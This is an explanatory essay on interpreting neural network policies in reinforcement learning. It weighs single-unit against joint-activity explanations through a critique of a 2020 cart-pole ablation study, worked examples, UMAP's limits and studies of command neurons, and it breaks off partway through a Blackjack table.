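# Single units or joint activity: what explains the behaviour of a neural network policy

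## Policy networks, hidden units and what it means to explain behaviour

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its situation, chooses an action and receives a reward, and training gradually shifts its choices towards actions that earn more reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action from what it observes. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, and training sets the thousands or millions of numbers in it. Researchers can read all of these numbers and still not know why the agent acts as it does. They also disagree about whether to look for the answer in single units of the network or in patterns that exist only across many units acting together.

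Cart-pole is the usual teaching example. A pole is hinged to the top of a cart that slides along a frictionless track. The *Cart Pole* page of Gymnasium, a software library of practice environments, describes the standard version. At each time step, the agent receives the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity, then pushes the cart left or right. Every step earns a reward of 1. The episode ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or 500 steps have passed. The highest possible return, or total reward in an episode, is therefore 500.

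The textbook overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the agent's goal as choosing the policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards. This goal does not constrain how the network computes its actions, so two networks could balance the pole equally well with very different internal computations. Whether single units or joint activity explains the behaviour is therefore an empirical question, and the answer may differ between networks.

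### Units, activations and two basic tools

A policy network for cart-pole passes the four observations through one or more hidden layers, which sit between the input and the output. Each layer consists of units, or artificial neurons. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function, often one that turns negative totals into zero. The result is the unit's activation at that time step. For example, a unit might have a weight of 1 on the pole's angle, 1 on its angular velocity and 0 on everything else, with a constant of zero. It is then active when the pole leans and falls to the right, and inactive when the pole leans and falls to the left. When the pole leans one way and swings the other, whether the unit is active depends on which of the two numbers is larger in size. The next layer takes these activations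 as its inputs, and the output layer turns the last hidden layer's activations into an action.

Trained units are rarely that tidy, and there are many of them. *How Do You Act?* (Meyes, Schneider and Meisen, 2020) used hidden layers of 400 and 300 units for two cart-pole tasks and a related pendulum task. A network of that size with four observations as input and one number as output has 121,900 connection weights.

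If each of the 400 units in a layer has its own axis, the layer's activations at one moment are a point in a 400-dimensional activation space. An episode of 500 steps gives 500 points, and joining them in order gives a path. A direction in this space is a weighted combination of units treated as a single variable, such as 0.6 times one unit minus 0.8 times another. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of causal methods for studying networks, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) point out that units already exist in the network, whereas someone has to find the coefficients that define a direction.

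The simplest measurement is the correlation between a unit's activation and the action, both recorded at every time step. It is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations, and it lies between −1 and 1. A value near 1 means the unit rises and falls with the action, and 0 means there is no linear relation.

Ablation goes further, because it changes the network. The experimenter switches off a unit or group of units and observes the effect on behaviour. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, and mean ablation sets it to its average over a set of recordings. Mueller and colleagues consider the mean more principled. Zero has no special meaning for a unit whose activation is normally near some other value, and setting it to zero may put the rest of the network in a state that never arose in training.

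### What an explanatory unit has to do

An "explanatory unit" is whatever we cite as the cause of a behaviour when we explain it. It may be one artificial neuron, a group of neurons, a direction or a path. We need some standard for choosing among these because plausible explanations can conflict. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, cite a case in which two research teams analysed the same algorithmic task and proposed contradictory mechanisms.

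One requirement is that the explanation be simpler than the network. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, observe that someone with the trained weights of a Go-playing network has a complete description of it but still cannot say how it prefers one move to another. They contrast Go with tic-tac-toe, where three rules are enough for unbeatable play across 255,168 possible games. They think understanding requires a compact description like this, and they doubt that networks trained on complicated domains have one. If they are right, the search for an explanatory unit may fail in the networks people most want to understand. Cart-pole is an easier case, because the rule "push towards the side to which the pole is falling" describes much of what a good policy does.

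Simplicity is also hard to measure, because different measures can rank rival explanations differently. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish the number of entities in an explanation, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that could generate it. For example, a direction across 400 units counts as one entity and a list of five important units counts as five, but the direction's description can be much longer because it takes up to 400 coefficients.

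An explanation should also predict behaviour in situations that were not used to build it. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), the main thing to explain about a network is how it generalises to unseen data. Gymnasium's cart-pole starts every episode with all four observations between −0.05 and 0.05, so the pole is nearly upright. An explanation built on such episodes should predict what the controller will do when the pole starts at ten degrees.

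The push-towards-the-fall rule might pass that test and still not explain the network, because it doesn't help predict what happens when someone switches off unit 212. An explanation of the network must also predict the effects of interventions. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts evidence using a ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The paper is about language models, but the ladder applies directly to policy networks. The first rung is association, such as a unit's activation correlating with pushes to the right. The second is intervention, where changing the activation changes the pushes. The third is the counterfactual, such as the claim that a different activation at step 340 would have saved the pole in this particular episode. Each rung requires stronger evidence than the one below it, so evidence for a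 claim on one rung is not enough to support a claim on the next.

The gap between the lower rungs matters most in practice because probes are popular. A probe is a simple model that learns to read some quantity out of a network's activations. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish information that is present in the activations from information that the later computation uses. A probe that recovers the cart's velocity shows only that the information is present. Hu and colleagues also caution that damage after an ablation shows that a component matters to the behaviour, but several different explanations of what the component does may fit the same damage.

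### Three senses of joint activity

These requirements are hard for claims about joint activity to meet. The claim that "the behaviour comes from all the units together" is compatible with any result, so it predicts nothing until someone specifies the pattern of activity. Meyes and colleagues, for example, attributed their controllers' success to the interplay between units, but "interplay" could mean at least three things.

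The weakest form of joint activity is a summed code, in which units add up to a signal that none of them carries alone. If the action is a weighted sum of activations, raising one unit's activation by a fixed amount has the same effect on the action whatever the other units are doing.

Interaction is stronger: the effect of one unit depends on the state of another. One unit might respond to the pole's lean and another to the cart nearing the end of the track, where the same lean calls for a different push. *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* (2017) gives the formal definition. A set of variables interacts when it is impossible to write the output as a sum of functions that each leave out one of those variables. For two variables, *DeepROCK* (2023) offers multiplication as the standard case, since no function of x plus a function of y equals x times y. A test needs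 four runs, with both units off, each on by itself, and both on:

f(on, on) − f(on, off) − f(off, on) + f(off, off)

The total is zero for any sum. For a product of two units that take the values 0 and 1, it is 1.

Whether hidden units interact in their effect on the action can depend on their layer. If the action is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activations, the effects of that layer's units add up, so the units cannot interact. Units in earlier layers can interact, because nonlinear units in later layers combine their activations.

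A coordinated sequence is joint activity over time, in which the order of the network's activation patterns matters. A walking robot has to lift a leg before swinging it forward, and it would fall if the same patterns came in another order. In a network without memory, the activations depend only on the present observation, so the order arises through the environment, as each action changes what the agent observes next. A recurrent network also takes its earlier activations as inputs, so the past affects the next step directly.

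Evidence for one of these is not evidence for another. If a weighted sum of 400 units predicts the action closely, that supports a summed code but doesn't show whether the units coordinate over time. A failed additivity test shows that units interact, but not that the order of their activity matters. A loop in activation space may come from units whose effects simply add, with each unit tracking the pole as it rocks back and forth.

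### A worked example with two units

A small calculation shows how far apart correlation and importance can be, even in a plain sum. Suppose the action is a number whose sign gives the direction of the push and whose size gives the force. The correct push is s. Two hidden units have the activations

h1 = 10 + c + s and h2 = 10 + c,

and the network computes its action as h1 − h2, which equals s. The 10 is a baseline. The quantity c is something irrelevant to the correct push that both units happen to pick up. Let c and s be independent with averages of zero, and let their standard deviations be 3 and 1.

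The variance of h1 is 9 + 1 = 10, and its covariance with the action is the variance of s, which is 1. Its correlation with the action is therefore 1/√10, or about 0.32, and h1 alone accounts for a tenth of the variance in the action. The correlation between h2 and the action is 0. Because c and s are independent, no probe could extract any information about the action from h2 alone, but the two units together determine the action exactly.

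Ablation leads to a different conclusion about h2. The table shows how each intervention changes the action and how far the resulting action is from the correct push.

| Intervention | Action becomes | Error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | s | 0 | 0 |
| Set h2 to its mean | c + s | c | 9 |
| Set h1 to its mean | −c | −c − s | 10 |
| Set both to their means | 0 | −s | 1 |
| Set h2 to zero | 10 + c + s | 10 + c | 109 |
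| Set h1 to zero | −10 − c | −10 − c − s | 110 |

When h2 is fixed at its mean, the action still contains the signal s, but also noise with three times the standard deviation of s. Zero ablation has the same effect and also shifts every action by 10, which is due more to the choice of zero than to the function of h2. h2 is indispensable here even though it has no correlation with the action and the code is only a subtraction.

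Mean ablation of both units does far less harm than mean ablation of either one alone, because the stray c vanishes along with the units that carried it. The changes in the action add up exactly, since c from one ablation and −c − s from the other make −s. The changes in squared error and in the agent's return do not, so someone who looked only at those scores could also mistake this result for an interaction. This failure of scores to add up is one reason why some researchers use the Shapley value, a unit's average contribution to performance over all orders in which units could be added to the network.

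Statisticians call a variable like h2 a suppressor variable. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, work through the same subtraction for a model's inputs, using the example of a system that detects epilepsy from one brain region and uses a sensor over a healthy region to cancel noise. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) argues that such a variable should not count as important, because it has no statistical relation to the model's prediction target. That is sensible when the explanation is meant to teach a doctor about epilepsy, but an explanation of the network's own output would be wrong if it left out h2.

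In this example, c moves both units at once, so their correlation is about 0.95 and the points form a long, thin cloud near the diagonal in activation space. The action is the position across the cloud's narrow width, along a direction that holds less than 3 per cent of the total variance. A search for the direction of greatest variance would find roughly c and miss the action.

### Four answers

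Researchers have proposed four kinds of explanatory unit for cases less transparent than this one. On the single-unit view, a modest number of individual units, each with a definable role, account for most of what a policy does. On the group view, the working parts are modules, which are sets of densely interconnected units with their own function. On the direction view, the network computes with weighted combinations of many units, and any one unit shows only a mixture of these combinations. On the path view, the explanation is the path that the whole network's activity takes through activation space over time.

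None of these ideas is new. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of concepts spread across many units to work by Geoffrey Hinton and others in 1986. By 1991, Jeffrey Elman was following the path of a small recurrent network's activity as it processed a sentence word by word. The choice between them is still open, and it matters because, according to *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), an analysis built on the wrong basic units is bound to fail.

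Single units are easier to search than joint activity, which favours the single-unit view. A layer of 400 units has only 400 single units to test, but 2^400 possible groups and infinitely many directions. Ease of search isn't evidence that an explanation is right, and Hu and colleagues recommend treating the choice of explanatory unit as a hypothesis and checking the neighbouring levels. If a unit responds to the pole's lean, the researcher should test whether the rest of the layer still encodes the lean without it. They should also test whether a handful of units could do the same job as any pattern they find across the whole layer.

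## The 2020 cart-pole study that proposed joint activity as the explanation

Neuroscientists have long worked out what parts of a brain do by damaging them and watching what changes. *Ablation of a Robot's Brain* (2018) applied this method to several neural network architectures. In 2020, Meyes and colleagues applied it to policy networks and knew of no earlier work that had done so. They concluded that the interplay between units matters more than the isolated behaviour of any single unit. Their results fit that conclusion, but they also fit the weaker conclusion that the contributions of many units simply add up to produce the action.

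### How the agents learned

The study covers three tasks, with a separately trained network for each. In cart-pole balance, the agent only has to keep the pole upright. In cart-pole swing-up, the pole starts out hanging down, and the agent has to move the cart to swing the pole up before balancing it. Pendulum swing-up has no cart, so the agent applies force to the pendulum itself. In all three tasks the action is a continuous value, unlike the choice between left and right in Gymnasium's version of cart-pole.

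The training algorithm was deep deterministic policy gradient, which Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*. It trains two networks. The actor, μ, is the policy network and turns a state s into an action. The critic, Q, estimates the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy. With the actor, the agent doesn't have to search a continuous range of actions for the best one at every time step, which would be too slow. An agent with only two possible actions could manage with a critic alone, by comparing the two estimates and taking the better action.

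The critic learns from single steps. Suppose action a takes the agent from state s to state s′ and earns the reward r. Training then moves Q(s, a) towards the target

y = r + γ Q′(s′, μ′(s′)),

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The actor learns from the critic through the chain rule:

change in μ's weights ∝ average of [∂Q/∂a × ∂μ/∂(weights)].

The first factor is the direction in which a small change in the action would raise the predicted return, and the second is how each weight affects the action. If the critic predicts a higher return for a slightly harder push to the right, the update shifts the actor's weights so that it pushes slightly harder that way in that state.

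Q′ and μ′ are copies of the two networks that follow the originals slowly, which keeps the critic's training target more stable. Lillicrap and colleagues found that learning without these copies was very poor in many environments. The algorithm also stores past steps and trains on random samples of them, because consecutive steps are too similar. During training it adds noise to the actions so that the agent tries new ones.

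After training, the policy is a fixed function from the current observation to an action. It has no memory, which matters for the cart-pole study's most surprising claim.

Meyes and colleagues trained each agent for 800,000 time steps. The healthy agents reached returns of 886.4 on cart-pole swing-up, −275.87 on pendulum swing-up and 1,000 on cart-pole balance. To compare the tasks, the researchers rescaled the returns so that the lowest in each task became 0 and the healthy agent's became 1.

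### Removing blocks of units

The study ablated units by sliding a window across one hidden layer in steps of 10 units. At each position, it set every unit in the window to zero for a whole episode and recorded the return. The windows ranged from 5 to 90 per cent of the layer. The return fell on average as the windows grew, but the effect depended heavily on the layer and the task, as the results for 30 per cent windows show.

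| Task | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole swing-up | Most windows lower the return | Nearly all windows lower it strongly |
| Pendulum swing-up | Most windows lower the return | A few lower it strongly; many have little effect or raise it |
| Cart-pole balance | No effect | Nearly all windows lower it strongly |

Cart-pole balancing generally still worked with up to half of the first layer's units removed, and pendulum swing-up performance dropped little with a third of the second layer's units removed. Where ablation did no harm, the researchers suspected that the network had spare capacity or that other units held the same information. Where removing units raised the return, they suspected that some units had been working against each other.

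The 2020 study also reported a division of labour between the layers. First-layer damage hurt the two tasks with a swing-up, and second-layer damage hurt the two tasks with a cart. The study inferred that the first layer represents how to swing the pole up and the second how to control the cart. But this compares three separately trained networks, so it is weak evidence of how one network divides its work. The cart-pole swing-up network has to do both jobs, and after one first-layer ablation it swung the pole up but failed to keep it balanced, which is evidence against the inference. The first layer may be robust in cart-pole balance because keeping a nearly upright pole upright takes a fairly simple response to small movements, which 400 units could hold many times over.

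In the first layer of the cart-pole swing-up network, zeroing either of two windows, units 100 to 119 or units 270 to 289, made the agent fail. Each window holds only 5 per cent of the layer.

Nobody removed any of the units alone, so the results don't establish that these are two working groups of 20 units. The loss of one indispensable unit in each window could have caused both failures. In that case, the single-unit view would have been right about this network, and the experiment could not have shown this directly.

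The overlap between windows allows an indirect check, which the study didn't make. With windows of 20 units and steps of 10, nearly every unit falls into two windows. Units 100 to 109 also belong to the window 90 to 109, and units 110 to 119 to the window 110 to 129. If a single unit caused the first failure, removing one of those neighbouring windows should cause a failure too. If the return stayed intact when each neighbouring window was removed, the first failure would require losses from both halves of its window, unless the extra removals happened to cancel the damage. That result would be evidence for joint activity. The study reports near-baseline returns for almost all the windows whose correlation patterns stayed close to the healthy agent's, but it does not list those windows by position.

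Grouping units by their number is another weakness. The numbering is arbitrary in a fully connected layer, since swapping units 105 and 300, along with their connections, would not change the network's actions. Twenty neighbours in the list are therefore no more likely to work together than twenty units picked at random. There are about 3 × 10³³ ways to pick 20 units out of 400, and the study tried a few dozen. A module scattered through the list would have lost only one or two units at a time in this procedure, and the agent might never have failed.

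The number of windows is uncertain. A window of w units moving in steps of 10 across N units has (N − w)/10 + 1 positions, rounded down. For 15 units in the 300-unit layer this gives 29, which matches the paper. For 20 units in the 400-unit layer it gives 39, but the paper also reports 29. The paper reports 29 windows of 30 per cent for both layers too, but the 300-unit layer should have 22. If there were only 29 windows of 20 units, starting from the first unit, they would have left the last hundred units untested. This does not affect the two failures, but we cannot tell how many others there might have been.

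### Correlations between units and actions

Meyes and colleagues next calculated the correlation between each unit's activation and the action over an episode. In the healthy agents these correlations were mostly weak. The researchers summarised each set of correlations by its mean and variance, and expected high values of both to go with low returns. They reasoned that a strongly correlated unit has specialised in pushing the cart one way, and that a policy that relies on such units is fragile. They compared this to image classifiers, where earlier work had linked reliance on highly selective units to memorising.

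Ablating units 100 to 119 gave a high mean, a high variance and a low return, which fitted the hypothesis. Ablating units 270 to 289 also gave a low return, but with a low mean and a low variance, so the researchers extended the hypothesis to include unusually small values. Elsewhere, the paper reports that this second ablation generally increased the correlations, which is hard to reconcile with a low mean. If very high and very low values both support the hypothesis, it amounts to little more than the observation that failing agents differ from healthy ones.

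Pendulum swing-up showed the opposite trend. Higher returns generally went with a high mean and a high variance, and ablations that pushed both above the healthy agent's level raised the return further. In cart-pole balance only low values went with high returns, and in cart-pole swing-up the best returns went with low variance. The researchers concluded that controlling a cart needs units with a generic involvement, while swinging up a pendulum needs units with specific roles. This is possible, but they arrived at it after seeing the results, which came from one trained network per task, so it is a hypothesis that still needs its own experiment. The pendulum result also limits the main conclusion, because in that task, one of three, the agents did better when individual units tracked the action more closely.

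It is also unclear whether the distorted pattern of correlations caused the failure or resulted from it. A policy network's actions change what it observes next, so an agent that drops the pole spends the rest of the episode in states that a successful agent rarely visits. Its correlations will change even if every surviving unit responds to each observation exactly as before. In the two-unit example from the previous section, the first unit's correlation with the action was 0.32. If the required push varied nine times as widely because the pole was swinging, the same unit with the same weights would have a correlation of 0.95. To find out, one could feed the healthy agent's recorded observations into the damaged network and recalculate the correlations, but the study compared only episodes in which each agent acted for itself.

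### Two paths during balancing

Correlations over a whole episode don't show when things happen, so the researchers also mapped each layer's activity over time with UMAP, a method for drawing high-dimensional data on a plane. UMAP links each data point to its nearest neighbours, with stronger links between closer points. It then arranges the points on the plane so that their links there match the original ones as closely as possible. Each point was the activity of a whole layer at one time step, and an episode of cart-pole swing-up gave 1,000 points.

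On the resulting map, the healthy agent's activity followed one path while the agent swung the pole up. It jumped to another when the cart reached the end of the rail and the agent had to slow the pole down. During balancing, the activity switched back and forth between two paths, one for each direction of the cart. These paths merged when the cart and pole were almost still, and separated again when the pole began to tip. When damaged agents failed, their activity left these paths. After one ablation in the second layer, the pole ended up spinning at high speed and the activity went round in a circle.

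Meyes and colleagues were most surprised that very similar states seemed to produce very different activations. They had expected the activity to settle towards a single point as the pole came to rest. They suggested that the network might encode information in time, so that the same state would produce a different activation depending on when it occurred.

The actor has no memory and its weights are fixed after training, so it cannot produce different activations from identical observations at step 200 and step 900. The observations on the two paths must therefore differ, and the obvious candidate is a small difference such as whether the pole is moving left or right. The networks also used layer normalisation, which subtracts a layer's average value at each time step and divides by the spread. When the spread is small, this can enlarge slight differences between states.

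Some separation is inevitable, because the network computes its action from its activations and can't switch from pushing left to pushing right unless they change. A single neuron would also have two "states" in this sense. A real gap between the two states would be informative, but a UMAP picture is poor evidence that there is one, rather than a continuous range of activity whose ends happen to correspond to opposite pushes.

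McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018) list several limits of UMAP in the paper that introduced the method. The axes of the map have no specific meaning. The method prioritises short distances over long ones, so the distance between two groups on the map is not a reliable guide to their distance in the data. It also assumes that the data lie on an underlying surface, so it can find structure in noise.

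Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, showed that UMAP and related methods are discontinuous, meaning that a data point's place on the map can jump even when the point moves smoothly. This is the problem most relevant to the two paths. In one demonstration, they drew 500 points from two overlapping clouds and mapped them with t-SNE, a close relative of UMAP. Depending on a setting, the map either pushed the points from the overlap to the edges of two overly tight clusters or broke the data into many small pieces. They found similar patterns in other methods of the family.

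Something like this may have happened with the activations of DeepRx, a neural network that decodes radio signals. *Out-of-Distribution Detection via Channelwise Feature Aggregation in Neural Network-Based Receivers* (2025) reports that UMAP made the clusters in one layer more compact but that they no longer matched meaningful differences between the signals. The paper suggests that the method may have split up a continuous space. *On UMAP's true loss function* (2021) advises researchers never to take insights from UMAP maps at face value and to validate them by experiment.

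The activity may well form two separate branches in the full 400-dimensional space, so the two paths are not necessarily an artefact. Comparing distances in that space with distances between the corresponding observations would be an easy check. Liu and colleagues also offer a score for how far a point on the map moves when its input changes moderately, which would show where the map is unreliable. Colouring the map by the pole's angular velocity would test whether the paths reflect the direction of motion.

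The thin paths in the activity are less surprising than they look, because four numbers describe the cart and pole completely. The activations of 400 units can therefore vary in at most four independent ways, however the network is organised. Tiwari, Gottesman and Konidaris (2025), in *Geometry of Neural Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Spaces*, prove a related result for two-layer policies trained with an actor and a critic. Under certain conditions, the states that such an agent can reach lie on a surface whose dimension is of the order of the number of action dimensions. Cart-pole has one action dimension, so its agent's states, and therefore its activations, should lie on surfaces of few dimensions.

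The comparison with damaged agents has the same weakness as the correlations. The researchers argued that the mapping from behaviour to activity is essential because agents with a distorted mapping fail. But an agent whose pole is spinning observes a spinning pole, so its activity would go round in a circle even if the network responded normally to every observation.

### From weak correlations to interplay

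Single units correlate only weakly with the action, but the layer as a whole has two distinct states that match the two directions of the cart. Meyes and colleagues inferred from these findings that units contribute as parts of a larger "conglomerate" and that their interplay is essential to the policy. They added that they had "only scratched the surface" of how to describe such patterns.

Weak correlations are what a plain sum would produce. Suppose each of 400 units has a correlation of 0.1 with the action and the rest of its variation is independent of the other units. No unit would look important, since each accounts for 1 per cent of the variance in the action. The sum of all 400 would still have a correlation of about 0.9 with it:

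0.1 / √(0.01 + 0.99/400) ≈ 0.90

This is only a summed code, whereas "interplay" suggests that the units interact. Testing for interaction requires removing units or groups both separately and together, which the researchers did not do.

The ablation results do not fill the gap. Damaging the second layer was especially harmful in the two cart tasks, but that is the last hidden layer, where the effects of units add up, apart from any function that limits the size of the output. So a policy can be very fragile even if the units in the damaged layer do not interact. Interaction is more plausible in the first layer.

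A unit can also have a weak correlation over a whole episode but a strong role in part of it. It might drive the swing-up during the first hundred steps and be inactive for the next nine hundred, or it might push left in one phase and right in another. In either case, its overall correlation would be low, but it could still be essential. Separate correlations for the swing-up, stabilisation and balancing phases would have shown whether any units behaved this way.

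The researchers acknowledged that the small number of agents severely limits how far their results apply. They used one network architecture and one training run per task, and training runs can differ widely. In a car-racing game, Lillicrap and colleagues found that, with the same algorithm and settings, some runs learned to complete a lap and others never learned a sensible policy. Two successful runs could also have different internal arrangements, which a study of one network cannot detect.

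### What came after

The researchers next planned to look for functional populations, which are groups of units that act together and are linked to particular behaviour. Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020) searched for such groups in *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, but in image classifiers. They trained the same network design separately on handwritten digits, Japanese characters and pictures of clothing. They then used UMAP the other way round, so that each point on the map stood for one unit. Units that responded similarly to about 10,000 test images lay close together.

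They coloured these maps in three ways: by how strongly each unit responded to an example image, by how selectively it responded to one class of image, and by how much accuracy the network lost when they removed that unit. Each colouring showed clusters, but the clusters did not match from one colouring to another. For example, the units that responded most strongly to trousers were not necessarily the most selective for trousers. They conclude that no single measure is enough to describe a unit's role.

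This complicates the idea of a functional population, because which units belong to it depends on the measure used to define it. The study went further than the cart-pole work in one respect by removing units one at a time. The paper acknowledges that this could not settle the question either, because a unit whose removal does damage may be important by itself or may be one link in an important path through the network.

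Richard Meyes, the first author of both papers, included this line of research in his dissertation, published as the book *Transparency and Interpretability for Learned Representations of Artificial Neural Networks* (2022). In an interview with the Institute for Technologies and Management of Digital Transformation at the University of Wuppertal, he said its contribution was to show which tasks individual neurons and whole areas of a network perform, and gave balancing a pendulum rod as one example. His wording is closer to localised function than to the interplay described in the 2020 paper.

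Nobody seems to have repeated the cart-pole study with more agents. Later experiments have used ablation on other policies, and some had a better criterion for choosing which units to remove than their position in a list. *The Emergence of Abstract and Episodic Neurons in Episodic Meta-RL* (2021) studied an agent that learns new tasks quickly and can recall tasks it has met before. The researchers ranked its units by a score meant to separate "episodic" units, which support recall, from "abstract" ones. When they removed abstract units, the agent took longer to fix its gaze on an object. Removing episodic units hardly affected that time until almost none were left, but it sharply reduced the agent's success on the first trial of a familiar task. Because both groups belong to the same network, their different effects are much better evidence for a division of labour than a comparison between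 three networks.

*Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (2022) summarised the response of each neuron in a small lane-following driving policy as a short logical rule, then removed the neurons that looked dispensable. Two of these mostly tracked the vehicle's speed, and another had no clear relation to the driving situation. Removing them made only a marginal difference, which shows that a unit can have a role that is easy to state and still contribute little to the task.

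*Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Norton, 2026) reports the most extensive of these experiments. Norton trained agents on four Atari games with several random starting points. In some agents, the layers that process the image kept their random initial weights, and only the later layers learned. Norton then counted how many of the 64 units in the next layer were active. Three such agents, trained on Pong with the same settings, had 5, 7 and 11 active units, while fully trained agents used all 64. Removing the active units reduced every agent's score to −21, the worst possible.

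This result means little for the fully trained agents, because removing all 64 units cuts the connection between the image and the action. For the others, it shows that the policy needed only a handful of units from that layer. In one version of Pong without random variation, some agents needed only one. That version is a weak test of real control, because an agent can master it by memorising a fixed sequence of moves. Norton removed the active units only as a set, so it remains unknown whether the 5, 7 or 11 units in the harder version interact or their separate effects add up.

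## The case for explaining a policy by its single units

On the single-unit view, many policies depend on a small number of units, each with a role that someone can describe. Some of Norton's Pong agents relied on only five, seven or eleven units in one layer, few enough to study one at a time.

The idea comes from neuroscience. The physiologist Horace Barlow knew that some cells in the frog's retina respond best to small moving objects, the kind a frog snaps at. In *Single Units and Sensation* (1972), he generalised from such findings to a "neuron doctrine", which holds that perception corresponds to the activity of a small selection of high-level neurons, each representing a pattern of events about as complex as those a word names. On this view, faster firing means greater certainty that the pattern is present.

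Barlow's doctrine holds that behaviour depends on organised interactions between cells, and that the cell is the right level at which to study those interactions. Evidence of interplay between units, which Meyes and colleagues looked for, would therefore not refute the single-unit view. That view would be hard to defend if the interacting units had no roles that anyone could describe.

Explaining behaviour by single units suits artificial networks better than brains, because a programmer can record every unit at every time step and switch any of them on or off. Units also have a special role in the computation. The nonlinear function in a layer acts on each unit separately, so rotating the axes of activation space before applying it would change what the network computes. This doesn't guarantee that each unit has one meaning, since a network may represent more features than it has units by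 spreading each feature across many of them, which researchers call superposition.

### Command neurons in evolved agents

Biologists call a nerve cell a command neuron if its activity sets off a whole pattern of behaviour. They have described such cells in crayfish, lobsters and sea slugs. Aharonov-Barki, Beker and Ruppin (1999), in *Emergence of Memory-Driven Command Neurons in Evolved Artificial Agents*, found units that work the same way in simulated agents. They evolved the agents over 10,000 to 30,000 generations instead of training them by reinforcement learning. In each generation, they scored 100 networks on food eaten minus poison eaten and bred the next generation from the better ones. The networks had 15 to 50 units, each either on or off, with feedback connections that allowed memory.

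The agents lived in a walled arena with poison scattered everywhere and food only in one corner. Most could sense little beyond the square they stood on and the three ahead. Successful agents switched between two modes. When exploring, they walked in straight lines and ignored anything to the side. When grazing, they turned towards nearby items and stayed in a small area.

A single unit, the command neuron, controlled the switch between exploring and grazing. When the researchers held this neuron on, the agent explored wherever it was, and when they held it off, the agent grazed. In one successful agent without a position sensor, they also held each internal unit in turn at its average activity, and only holding the command neuron significantly changed the score.

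The researchers also explained how the unit worked in agents of this kind. It is normally on, and eating switches it off. At each later step it has some chance of switching on again, which in the best agent was 0.51 next to a wall and 0.08 elsewhere. The unit thus acts as a short-term memory of the last meal, and an agent that keeps finding food keeps grazing. To test this, the researchers replaced the unit's activity with random draws from a rule containing only these two probabilities, and left the rest of the network running. With the best choice of probabilities the agent scored 0.39, against 0.42 for the best evolved agent. The agent thus kept most of its performance when the description replaced the unit, a demanding test that few explanations of a unit have passed.

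Recordings alone would have been misleading, because the same pattern of activity came from a map in agents with a position sensor and from a memory in agents without one. Both kinds of agent had a command neuron that was quiet in the food zone and active outside it. When the researchers moved the food, the neuron in agents with the sensor kept responding to the old location, and those agents scored almost nothing. In agents without the sensor, the quiet area moved with the food.

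The study itself shows limits to this result. The input that switches the command neuron back on comes from the joint activity of the other internal units, although none of them mattered much when clamped alone. Aharonov-Barki and colleagues drew a simplified diagram in which one constant input replaces all these units, but warned that the real network would not work that way. Agents they evolved for an arena with food in the middle also switched modes, but no single unit was responsible.

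Ruppin (2001), in *Evolutionary Autonomous Agents*, reports that in more complex agents the contributions of single units did not accurately predict the damage from removing several at once. Command neurons exist, but an agent can succeed without one.

### Units matched to logical formulas

A command neuron is easy to recognise because it changes the agent's overall behaviour. Jiang, Huang and Zuo (2025), in *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, look for subtler roles by matching each unit to a logical formula about the agent's situation. They begin with simple statements that are true or false in any state. For a simulated lunar lander, examples are "the left leg is touching the ground" and "the horizontal position is between 0 and 0.25". They then combine these into longer formulas using "and", "or" and "not".

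They sample 10,000 states and record where the unit's activation is above zero and where each formula is true. The score of a formula is its Jaccard similarity with the unit:

score = (states where the unit is active and the formula is true) / (states where at least one of these holds)

If a unit is active in 1,000 states, a formula is true in 1,000 states, and 900 of those states are the same, the score is 900/1,100, or about 0.82. A search combines promising formulas, keeps the ten best in each round, and stops when formulas reach a length of five. One lander unit matched the formula "the left leg or the right leg is touching the ground".

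In their detailed examples, Jiang and colleagues study value networks, which work like a critic without an actor because the agent takes the action with the highest estimated return. They also report similar structures in a lander trained with a separate policy network, but all their tests use the value networks.

Unit 5 of the lander has a more elaborate formula. It should be active in either of two situations:

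- the lander is not just left of centre, it is not tilted far in the negative direction, and either its horizontal velocity is between −0.4 and 0.2 or its position is between 0.25 and 0.4;
- the lander is tilted far in the positive direction.

Jiang and colleagues took a state in which the lander was right of centre, at x = 0.27, with a slight positive tilt. The formula was true, unit 5 had an activation of 4.00, and the agent fired its left engine. They then changed only x, to −0.24. The formula became false, the activation fell to −4.48, and the agent fired its main engine instead. They take this to confirm their interpretation.

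The fall in activation supports the formula as a description of when unit 5 is active. The change of engine is much weaker evidence that unit 5 affects the choice. Moving the lander from one side of the pad to the other changes the input to the whole network, so any other unit that depends on position changes too. A competent controller would often choose a different engine there, whatever unit 5 did. A proper test would keep x at 0.27 and set unit 5 to −4.48, or move the lander and hold unit 5 at 4.00.

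A reader can do a rough version of that test by hand with the paper's Blackjack results. The player tries to beat the dealer without going over 21, and can either stick with the current total or hit, which means drawing another card. The network receives the player's total, the dealer's visible card, and whether the player has an ace that can count as 11. The table lists the five units that the paper presents as representative, and the weights that connect them to the two estimates.

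| Unit | Best formula | Score | Weight on "stick" | Weight on "hit" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | Total is 17 to 21 | 0.92 | 0.371 | 0.157 |
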